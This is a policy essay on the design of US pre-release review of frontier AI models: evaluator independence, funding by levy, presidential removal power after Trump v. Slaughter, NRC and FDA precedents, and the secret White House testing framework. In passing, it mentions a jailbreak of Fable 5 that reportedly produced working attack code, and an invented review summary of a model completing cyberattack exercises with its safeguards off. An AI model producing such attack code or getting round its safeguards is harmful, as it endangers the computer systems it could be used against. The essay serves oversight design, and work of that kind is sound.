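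Anthropic's other main arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, is weaker. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The fee is probably a small part of Accenture's revenue, but Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation.

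Some proposals would put private evaluators under public supervision. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would not require evaluators to be licensed. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among AI companies about a standards body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested one like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, SEC-supervised body that American brokers must join and fund.

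The arrangements give developers different amounts of control:

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | The government, if the developer agrees to testing | Taxpayers | The developer or the government |
| Boeing's engineers since 2022 | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | Boeing or the FAA |
| September accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
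| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, without lab funding | Anthropic or METR |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer | Probably the developer, by changing verifier |
| A body modelled on FINRA | The body | All member companies | The body |

Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed one. Evaluators that want more work therefore have a reason to be lenient. A body like FINRA avoids this problem because no company chooses its own examiner, though the largest members might still influence its rules.

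### Why use insiders or private firms at all?

A reviewer that lacks developers' expertise might be independent but easy to mislead. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He also said that a million documents can be as useless to auditors as none, so they need to talk to a company's staff.

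But he and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, doubt that auditors can stay impartial while working alongside those staff every day. Edwards called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic responds that bank regulators also place examiners inside the largest banks. That is a fair precedent for giving evaluators desks and documents, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the result.

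Private evaluators can also be faster. They can hire outside the civil service and pay market salaries. An embedded team can learn a developer's systems while a model is still in training, so it already knows something about them when a 30-day review begins. If three companies launched models in the same week, a government could send some of the work to private firms instead of making two of the companies wait.

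These are good reasons to let private evaluators gather evidence, but doing so doesn't require letting the developer choose the evaluator or letting the evaluator decide whether the model goes on sale.

### What independence costs in days

An experiment with factories in India offers some of the best evidence on how to make private auditors more honest. In the state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of 473 factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

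Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because most of the changes were introduced at the same time, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The dangers of an AI model are much harder to measure than pollution, so repeated tests would not settle every disagreement.

Any of these changes would be possible in AI. The table estimates their effect on a 30-day review, using invented but plausible staffing figures.

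| Remedy | Effect on a 30-day review | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory access | None, or a few days saved | The law must specify the kind of access |
| Random assignment of evaluators | None with a pool approved in advance; perhaps ten days without one | Some evaluators will not know the developer's systems |
| Pooled levy | None | Developers pay even in years when they release nothing |
| Cooling-off periods | One or two days added | Harder recruitment |
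| Competitive public pay | About a day saved | $10 million a year for 50 testers |
| Repeating 20 of 100 developer tests | Ten days of one team's time | Less time to look for new dangers |

Mandatory access should come first, because the other protections do little if a developer can withhold its model. It would also save the time that testers now spend negotiating for access. The law should give testers access to the developer's staff and records as well as the model, and let them use their own computers where security allows.

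A regulator can assign evaluators at random in minutes if it has already checked their qualifications and security. If it waits until a developer applies, those checks could take up a third of the review. The field is so small that excluding evaluators with ties to the developer might leave only three or four to draw from.

A levy on developers would pay for the work without letting any of them reward a particular result. If a reviewer needed 52 testers at $500,000 each per year, including computing, the levy would have to raise $26 million a year. Fifteen developers sharing it equally would pay about $1.7 million each. Congress should set the levy for long periods, so that companies can't renegotiate the reviewer's duties every five years as drug companies do. A flat annual levy would also avoid the NRC's problem with fee caps, which make the regulator absorb the cost of an unexpectedly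 long review.

Cooling-off periods slow reviews indirectly, by leaving jobs empty for longer. Suppose a reviewing body has 40 posts and ten people leave each year. If stricter rules raised the time needed to replace each person from four months to six, an average of five posts would be vacant instead of about three. The remaining staff would need 31 or 32 days to do work that previously took 30.

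The rules should therefore be narrow. A tester who came from OpenAI could work on other companies' models for the first two years. For people leaving, the 2020 aviation law is a moderate example. It bars former FAA certification engineers, for two years, from representing a manufacturer they oversaw in its dealings with the agency, but lets them do other work for that manufacturer. A complete ban on working for developers would deter many good applicants.

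Higher pay would make any such rule easier to accept. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The SEC already has its own higher pay scale. Giving 50 AI testers an extra $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is CAISI's whole budget but very little for the companies under review. If the extra pay cut the time to fill a vacancy from four months to two, the 30-day review would take about 29 days.

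Repeating developers' tests takes the most time. Suppose a developer submits 100 results, five of them misleading, and each test takes half a day to repeat. If testers repeat 20 at random, they have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, they would have to repeat 45, which would occupy one team for more than 22 days. If 20 of the results were misleading, testers would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one by repeating only ten.

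Repeating a random sample of tests is a good way to detect a developer that misreports often, but it could easily miss a single false assumption like the one about MCAS. Testers should always repeat the few tests that matter most to the decision and choose the rest at random.

The FAA now uses a form of sampling at Boeing. Since September 2025, it has let the company issue final airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer with a good record supply more of the evidence, and take the work back if the regulator's own tests gave different results.

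## Where in government should the reviewer sit, and can it be independent of the President?

Congress probably can't make an AI licensing body legally independent of the President. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the President may dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, and a body that can block a model would almost certainly exercise that power. Moving the reviewer from one department to another would change its expertise and speed more than its exposure to White House pressure. But Congress can still make political interference slower and easier to see.

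### What the Supreme Court decided

For 91 years, Congress could protect members of regulatory commissions from dismissal. The main precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), upheld a law that let the President remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats anyway, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

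Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to one President. Nobody can run a government alone, so the President has to act through subordinates. Roberts argued that if the President can't dismiss them, they use his power without answering to him, and voters can't hold him responsible for what they do. He also cited James Madison, who argued in the first Congress in 1789 that legislators had no right to limit the President's power of removal.

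*Humphrey's Executor* had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts rejected both labels because, in his view, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. The FTC did so by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies itself and taking them to court.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on dismissing such officials and that early American views on the subject varied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Clark, Cheuk and Farah reported in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026) that she also named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

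On the same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. The justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while she fights the dismissal. Roberts again relied on history, noting that Congress had set up national banks in 1791 and 1816, and that most or all of their directors answered to private shareholders. He took this as evidence that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians.

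An AI regulator might have equally good reasons for independence. A President facing an election might want to rush out a popular model, much as he might want low interest rates. But the Federal Reserve's exception depends on a precedent from 1791, and AI regulation has no precedent that old. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) makes the same point about the NRC, which dates only from the 1970s. Even the Federal Reserve's exception is contested. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

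A body that licensed AI models would carry out a law against private parties by writing binding safety standards, refusing permission to release models and punishing companies that ignored it. Wilf-Townsend (2026) concludes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the ruling takes an independent AI commission "off the table".

The justices formally decided only the FTC's case. But a day later they declined to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). This set no precedent, but it left the dismissal in place. The board mainly hears federal employees' complaints about how their agencies treated them, so it has much less power over private companies than an AI licensing body would.

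### How the White House gained control of the NRC

Trump had tightened his control of the NRC long before the ruling. On the evening of Friday 13 June 2025, the White House emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, to say that he no longer had a job. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Hanson found the message on Monday morning.

Hanson's term ran until 2029, and no President had previously dismissed a sitting NRC commissioner, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The White House did not accuse him of neglect or misconduct. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Hanson called the dismissal illegal but did not challenge it in court, according to Morgan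 Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), so no court ruled on it.

Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned at the end of July, citing family reasons. That left three members, the minimum for a quorum, so one more dismissal would have stopped the commission from voting. Two new Republicans joined in December, giving their party a 3–2 majority.

The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, also gained influence over the NRC. Congress had separated promotion from safety regulation in 1974, yet one of the department's lawyers now sat with the NRC's top manager and top lawyer on a committee that proposed changes to the agency and its rules. Three people told Camacho about a White House meeting at which the President's head of personnel made clear to Caputo that the Energy Secretary was in charge. Three current officials said that the NRC made major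 decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House, and sometimes on their instructions.

These sources were all anonymous, and two Energy Department officials said that the DOGE representative at the NRC had not told commissioners how to vote on particular matters. A remark that the NRC would "rubber-stamp" designs other departments had approved is also weak evidence, because accounts differ about who said it and what the speaker meant. But Hanson's dismissal and the White House review of NRC rules are on the public record.

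That review began with a February 2025 executive order that required the NRC to send its significant draft rules to OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. The public sees a draft only after the NRC and OIRA agree on it. The NRC told Camacho that the President decides if they can't agree. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there in February 2026. A person familiar with the talks said OIRA wanted "no daylight between the White House and the NRC".

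*The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private meeting in February 2026 at which former NRC commissioners and senior staff discussed what would happen if the commissioners refused to accept OIRA's changes. One participant expected the chairman to negotiate with the White House, but thought a majority of commissioners would still have to approve the result. Four months later, *Slaughter* made that vote a much weaker protection, because the President can probably dismiss anyone who votes no. According to the National Law Review, he can also dismiss an agency head who refuses to submit rules to OIRA at all.

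OIRA review would mainly delay an AI regulator's rules about testing. Officials could still decide on individual models without sending each decision to OIRA. But they would need to revise their tests and capability thresholds often, and a threshold that spent seven months under White House review could be out of date before anyone used it.

### The case for presidential control

NRC chairman Ho Nieh defends closer ties with the administration. In June, he said that "independence does not mean isolation" and argued that the agency shouldn't cut itself off from the country's needs, including its need for more electricity (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

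Others defend presidential control on democratic grounds. Rogers (2026), in *The executive branch needs an executive*, points out that voters can fire a president but not a commissioner. This matters for AI because the decision to release a model depends on values as well as measurements. Testers might find that a model would speed up medical research but slightly raise the risk of a biological attack. Their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide whether the public should accept that risk.

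Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was never fully independent. Presidents chose its members and approved its budget requests, and Congress also pressured it. Commissioners were also slow. After Congress ordered reforms in 2019, they took an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules that staff sent them, although their own procedures allowed 18 to 60 days. They finished only a fifth of these votes on time, yet no President removed a commissioner for neglecting the job.

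Those are good reasons to doubt that an independent commission would review AI well. But voters can hold a President responsible only for decisions they know he made. If OIRA changes a rule in private and the commission publishes it under its own name, the public can't tell whom to blame.

Elections are also a poor check on decisions about a single company. Few people would change their vote because the White House had held back one model for two months, even if the delay ruined its developer. Wilf-Townsend worries that a few dominant AI companies could make deals with the government for favourable treatment, and a President who controlled approvals would have a lot to offer them.

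It is hard to know how much legal protection from dismissal ever achieved. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects the ruling to increase the President's power only slightly. But Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, told Clark and colleagues that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission resisted Trump's first-term efforts to favour coal, and that she strongly doubted it would do so again. This is only one case, but it suggests that the protection sometimes changed the outcome.

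### Comparing possible homes

The table compares seven places where an AI reviewer could sit, assuming it could block a model. The ratings are judgements because none of these bodies has run an approval system for AI.

| Home | Expertise | Speed | Secrecy | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Has tested dozens of models, but is very small | Could start at once, but would soon have a backlog | Can run classified tests; has stopped publishing reports | High |
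| Warner's board, also in Commerce | Would have to recruit or borrow from CAISI | Months to set up | Depends on its rules | High |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Excellent on hacking, narrower on other dangers | Fast for cyber tests | Very strong, so outsiders could check little | High |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons, biology and supercomputing | Could start soon, using existing laboratories | Strong | High |
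| New department | Would have to recruit | Probably years to work well | Depends on its rules | High |
| Multi-member commission | Depends on its members and staff | Slow if members must vote on each model | Members can disagree in public | High, but the President must win over or dismiss several people |
| British-style institute inside a ministry | Strong, with more than 100 technical staff | Has tested models in about a week | Publishes some findings | High from ministers, lower for ordinary staff |

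Almost every agency that could house the reviewer is highly exposed to presidential control, so the other columns probably matter more than they did before *Slaughter*. The NSA is the obvious place to test models' hacking abilities, and it can protect dangerous findings. But a developer whose model it rejected might never see the evidence, and the NSA's director has no special protection from removal. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh from that post in April 2025 without giving a public reason.

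The Energy Department covers more of the relevant science. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, study dangerous pathogens and run some of the world's fastest computers. But in November 2025, Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, so the department would be judging a technology it was also supposed to advance. Congress split nuclear regulation from promotion because of the same conflict. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict because it exists partly to help American companies sell their products.

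A new department could avoid inheriting such a conflict, but it would take a long time to work properly. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003, months after Congress created it from 22 existing agencies, and government auditors listed its management as high-risk for more than a decade. Sanders and Casar's proposed AI department would probably be smaller and simpler, but it would still need laboratories, security clearances and experienced staff before it could do a serious review. The President could also fire its Cabinet secretary at will.

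A commission would still let dissenters explain their objections publicly, for example if three members wanted to approve a risky model and two didn't. But if AI commissioners voted as slowly as the NRC's did on policies and rules, a vote would take six times as long as a 45-day review. They would then have to leave most decisions to staff and vote only on appeals.

The British model depends less on law than on a tradition of politically neutral civil servants, and it does little to protect the institute's purpose. In February 2025, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. Parliament could give the institute more legal independence, as it did for Britain's nuclear regulator, without facing a case like *Slaughter*. Congress couldn't do the same, so an American version would be much like CAISI with more money.

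In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman suggests separating measurement from decisions, so that CAISI and accredited private testers would establish what a model can do and accountable officials would decide how to respond. Freedman runs a nonprofit that promotes such testers, but the idea is sensible because presidents have a legitimate say in how much risk to accept but not in the test results.

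A reader commenting on Freedman's article asked what would make an administration respect a measurement it disliked. Only a law requiring officials to wait for the measurement would do that. Lutnick faced no such requirement when he restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. A law could bar officials from approving or refusing a model until the testers had filed their findings, with an exception of a few days for emergencies.

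A much larger CAISI would be the most practical place to run the tests, with the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories doing the classified work. A separate, Senate-confirmed official should make the final decision. This arrangement would use existing expertise, and the President would have to overrule the testers' findings instead of shaping them.

### Safeguards inside the agency

Congress can still add protections that don't limit the President's power to dismiss the person in charge. Some are on firmer legal ground than others:

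| Safeguard | Legal position after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|
| Party balance | Untested |
| Fixed terms without protection from dismissal | Probably lawful |
| Published staff findings | Probably lawful, as a rule of procedure |
| Logged White House contacts | Untested for the President's own conversations |
| Inspector general | Lawful if the President can dismiss the inspector |
| Secure funding | Probably lawful; the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement in 2024 |
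| Court review of decisions | Lawful |
| Judges as deciders | Lawful if the government sues to block a model; untested if developers need a judge's permission |

Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) says people may challenge both party-balance requirements and fixed terms. Fixed terms look more likely to survive, because Roberts noted with approval that Madison had proposed one for a Treasury official whom the President could dismiss early. But they don't offer much protection, since Hanson had four years left in his term when Trump fired him.

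Even if a party-balance requirement is lawful, the President could easily evade it. Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission on the NRC's pattern, with at most three members from one party and a quorum of three. The President could dismiss both members from the other party and leave their seats empty. He couldn't fill those seats with members of his own party, but the three remaining members would still make a quorum.

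The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring more than a simple majority as another option. If every decision needed four votes, the President could stop the commission from acting by dismissing two of its five members. This would block every new model if the expiry rule forbade release without a decision, or end the reviews if the rule permitted it. A four-vote rule would therefore be dangerous unless some other official could decide when the commission couldn't.

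Publishing the staff's findings would protect better against quiet interference. The President could overrule the testers, but he couldn't easily pretend that they agreed with him. But he might try to replace them first. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling left open whether he can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials, and that it may affect civil service protections. Congress could try to protect CAISI's chief tester from dismissal, as long as the rest of the system would still work if a court struck down that protection.

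A contact log would record who at the White House had asked about a model, when, and what they wanted. It would deter officials who don't want their names on a request, but not those who call a friend at the agency off the record. Congress could go further and ban private contacts about a case during a formal hearing. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court held that an existing ban of this kind applied even to the President and his staff. *Slaughter* gives a President new arguments against that ruling, since it treats regulators as his assistants.

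An inspector general could investigate whether officials had favoured one company, but probably not before a 30-day review ended. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Secure funding has a similar weakness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress doesn't have to approve its budget each year. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025, the acting head Trump had chosen told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need its next payment. A levy on AI developers could protect a reviewer from budget disputes in Congress, but the reviewer's head could still refuse to spend the money.

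Court review is the most reliable of these safeguards for developers, but it protects them from unfair refusals much better than it protects the public from careless approvals. The Regulatory Review points out that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a President can't simply tell a regulator to adopt a convenient one. But courts act only after the decision, and only if someone with an injury sues. A company that can't sell its model has an obvious injury. If the White House pushes through the approval of a dangerous model, the people it might harm don't yet know who they are, and a court would probably reject their case as speculative.

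### Deciders the President can't dismiss

Having judges decide, as Cruz prefers, would protect companies from politically motivated refusals if the government had to sue to block a model. But if the White House told its lawyers not to sue, no judge could stop a dangerous release. Congress couldn't let an independent agency decide whether to sue either, because the Supreme Court has placed the power to bring such cases at the core of executive authority.

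A different law could forbid release until a judge granted the developer's application. Even a company the President favoured would then have to persuade someone he couldn't fire. But federal courts normally settle disputes between opposing sides, and an application might have no opponent. The law could require the testers to argue for refusal, but the President might control them.

A specialist court might work better, because its judges could learn the technology. A possible model is the US Tax Court, whose judges serve 15-year terms and whom the President may remove only for stated causes. *Slaughter* left open whether such protection is constitutional, so it would be legally uncertain from the start for judges on a specialist AI court.

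Congress could also set up its own testing laboratory. The Supreme Court left room for bodies that help Congress with work "of an investigative and informative nature", although that room is narrow, according to the National Law Review. The laboratory could test models and publish the results even if the White House disliked them. The laboratory couldn't block a release, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. It is unclear whether the laboratory could force a developer to hand over a model.

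Using private evaluators would partly shield reviews from presidential pressure. As Wilf-Townsend points out, the President can't dismiss an audit firm's managers, and the law could require a formal process before the government ended a firm's contract. But a firm that wanted another contract would still have a reason to please the administration. Giving the firm the final decision would raise another problem, because the Supreme Court may limit how much government power Congress can give to private bodies.

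State regulators answer to governors rather than the President. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Wilf-Townsend. These audits are not approval before release, but their results could show that a federal decision ignored a serious danger. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding such audits and would rely instead on a Commerce Secretary whom the President can fire at any time.

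## What should be heard in public, explained in writing or kept secret?

An AI regulator should explain every decision in writing and publish most of the explanation, but it shouldn't hold a public hearing on each model. Writing the explanation might take two days, while a hearing could take half of a 30-day review. Some evidence has to stay secret because it would help people attack computers or make weapons. The White House has gone much further and withheld even the rules for its voluntary reviews.

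Hearings, written findings and disclosure of evidence are separate forms of openness, though demands for openness often conflate them. A hearing lets people question a decision before officials make it. Written findings come with the decision and explain what officials concluded and why. Disclosure lets outsiders see the test results and other evidence, so they can judge whether it supports the conclusion. An agency could hold a lively hearing and then announce a decision without giving reasons, or publish careful reasons based on evidence that nobody else may see.

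### Hearings and advisers at the NRC

In 1956 an expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the NRC's predecessor that there was too little information to show that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The agency kept the report secret and issued a construction permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 with a law that formally established the committee, made its reports on reactor applications public and required a hearing on each application, even if nobody objected.

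A hearing is still mandatory for construction permits and combined licences. The commissioners question their own staff and the company, usually with no opponent present. A contested hearing is more like a trial. A neighbour, a state or a campaign group must raise a specific objection and show that the licence could affect its interests. A panel of administrative judges then rules on the objection.

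The advisory committee meets mostly in public, and the NRC can reject its advice. In 2020 the committee warned that after some accidents in NuScale's small reactor, water with too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, could collect in the reactor and restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design to help the water mix. This is only one case, but it shows that a second group of experts can be useful late in a review.

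The NRC also keeps a public docket, an online file with the application, the staff's questions and the company's answers. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must explain in a sworn statement why disclosure would hurt the company, and normally supplies a public version without the secret parts. In a contested hearing, the judges can let an opponent's lawyers read those parts if the lawyers promise to keep them confidential.

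### What the 2026 changes removed

In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) stopped requiring the official presiding at a mandatory hearing to decide whether the staff's environmental review was adequate, and whether to issue the licence after weighing its costs, benefits and alternatives. The commission had dropped similar requirements for safety findings in 2007. It reasoned that the law requires a hearing but doesn't prescribe how to hold it or what anyone must conclude. The commission must still hold the hearing, but no one has to reach a decision there.

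The NRC's main argument for the change was that it would save time. If the hearing doesn't have to produce findings, the commission can hold it earlier, while staff are still working, so the licence doesn't have to wait for it. The agency did not estimate how many days this would save. The saving would matter most under the President's 18-month limit, which includes hearings.

In an early hearing, commissioners can't question staff about conclusions the staff haven't reached. The NRC could reply that an uncontested hearing adds little because commissioners supervise the staff and can question them at any time, but a hearing also lets the public watch the questioning. The NRC treated the change as procedural and made it without inviting public comment.

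The advisory committee also faces a cut, because President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's work to the legal minimum. In its September timetable, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed a rule rescinding some of the committee's functions for 30 September, with no earlier proposal for public comment. The NRC planned to issue it as a "direct final rule", a faster procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. A separate rule to speed up contested hearings was due on 20 October, after a 30-day comment period.

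The NRC can't abolish the committee this way, because the Atomic Energy Act requires the committee to report on applications to build or run a power reactor. Reformers are right that the committee goes over questions staff have already answered, and that preparing for its meetings takes staff time. Skipping the committee's review makes sense for the tenth copy of a familiar reactor, but less sense for a new design like NuScale's.

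### What the FDA publishes

The FDA also asks committees of outside experts to discuss some drugs in public and vote on them. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either consult a committee or explain in its decision letter why it didn't. In November 2020, ten advisers rejected the main evidence for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, one was uncertain and none accepted it. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three advisers resigned. The vote didn't stop the approval, but because it was public, people could see that the agency had overruled its advisers.

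After approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA has 30 days to publish its staff's reviews. The law requires a summary of any disagreements within the team and how the agency resolved them. It also forbids managers from altering a scientist's review once it is final. An AI law should copy that last rule almost word for word, since it would stop a political appointee from rewriting the testers' conclusions.

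Until recently, the FDA rarely published its letters rejecting a drug, so companies could describe the reasons however they liked. A 2015 study in the *BMJ* by Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The companies mentioned only about 14% of the FDA's points. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients taking the drug, and only one press release mentioned it.

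In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 past rejection letters, mostly for drugs it had later approved. It released 89 more that September and promised to publish future letters, with trade secrets removed, soon after sending them. A similar practice would have helped outsiders judge the conflicting accounts that Anthropic and the administration gave of Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026.

Unlike publishing a review after the decision, holding a public meeting beforehand can delay the product. A federal advisory committee must normally give 15 days' notice of a meeting, and its members need time to read the evidence.

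### The framework nobody may photograph

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the testing framework required by Executive Order 14409, but refused to publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for covered models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* pointed out that the order doesn't classify the framework. The order doesn't require anyone to publish it either. A White House official said the government would not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

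The government could keep its hacking exercises secret and still tell developers how to apply, when the 30 days begin and which officials take part. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports the White House's stronger argument for secrecy, that national security tests may contain classified information, but the order already protects those tests separately.

Even the companies that saw the framework had trouble using it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials showed them the final text at a meeting in early August but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they had to rely on memory. Its sources said it was still unclear how to approach the government, who would review a model and which models counted.

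Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, and that it defines neither phrase clearly. Companies should reportedly submit a model that is nearly ready to launch instead of an early checkpoint. During the review, they would have to store it securely, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access. A developer that didn't know these rules could submit the wrong version, or plan a month of internal work with a model its staff could barely use.

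The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This spares their developers a review, but Nolan found that some feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others didn't know whether they could submit a model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the briefings. However, Forlini reported that several smaller companies attended the August meeting. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, while start-ups that weren't invited couldn't read the finished framework.

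On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of it, but wanted to see its standards, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needed these to write its own law.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." It seeks the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

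The lawsuit has so far revealed very little. The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from it except that two White House technology officials had joined the discussions. On 30 October the government withheld all of the next 30 records, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government said it could not release even part of them, and found no court ruling on whether this was lawful.

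The government gave several legal grounds for withholding the framework. One covers information classified for national security, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the remark may have been careless. Another ground protects internal deliberations and legal advice, but it is weaker for a finished policy because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that an agency can't use it to hide the rules it applies. The government also claimed a privilege for presidential communications, which may be harder to overcome.

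Most of the other records were emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model early. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists. That is a reasonable ground for withholding them, since thieves would want a list of organisations with powerful hacking tools. But it doesn't justify hiding the criteria for choosing the partners.

CAISI has also been silent about its test results because officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it in June to stop publishing until the government had carried out the executive order, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

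### What should stay secret

Attack methods are the clearest case for secrecy. If testers find a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, publishing it would let anyone use it until the developer fixed the weakness. The same goes for flaws that a model discovers in other companies' software. This secrecy can usually be temporary. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to repair one before publishing the details.

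Biological details may need to stay secret for much longer. If a model gives testers a better way to grow a dangerous virus, no software update will make that method harmless. Even a summary can reveal too much if it names the step the model helped with. The public could instead learn that the model gave novices substantial help with a biological task and that the reviewer required stronger safeguards.

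Trade secrets include a model's design, its training methods and how its safeguards work. Developers will tend to claim secrecy for too much, since it can be hard to tell from a claim form whether a result is valuable or just embarrassing. Requiring a sworn statement, as the NRC does, is a good way to limit this. A reviewer should also keep its unused test questions secret.

Much of the remaining information could be public, including the review dates, the version tested, the testers' level of access, the types of test and the reasons for the decision. For Fable 5, officials could have withheld the prompt but disclosed that the reported jailbreak produced working attack code, and said whether older models could write the same code. Outside experts could then have debated whether that justified a shutdown.

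A public notice that a model was refused release because it is exceptionally good at hacking could encourage someone to steal it. The reviewer should be able to delay publishing the notice for a few weeks while the developer improves its security, but should still give the developer its reasons immediately.

### A written decision

The decision document should have a public summary of about five pages. For an invented model, it might read:

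> The reviewer permits public release of version 4.1 with the safeguards listed below. Six testers had full access for 28 days. The model completed 3 of 40 cyberattack exercises with safeguards on and 31 with them off. The reviewer accepts the remaining risk, provided that the developer blocks repeated attempts and does not release the weights. One tester disagreed because the team spent only two days on biological risks.

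The figures show that safety depends heavily on the safeguards, and the dissent points to a gap in the testing, but a reader would not learn how to attack anything. The reviewer would also have to state which standard it applied and why it accepted 3 successes out of 40.

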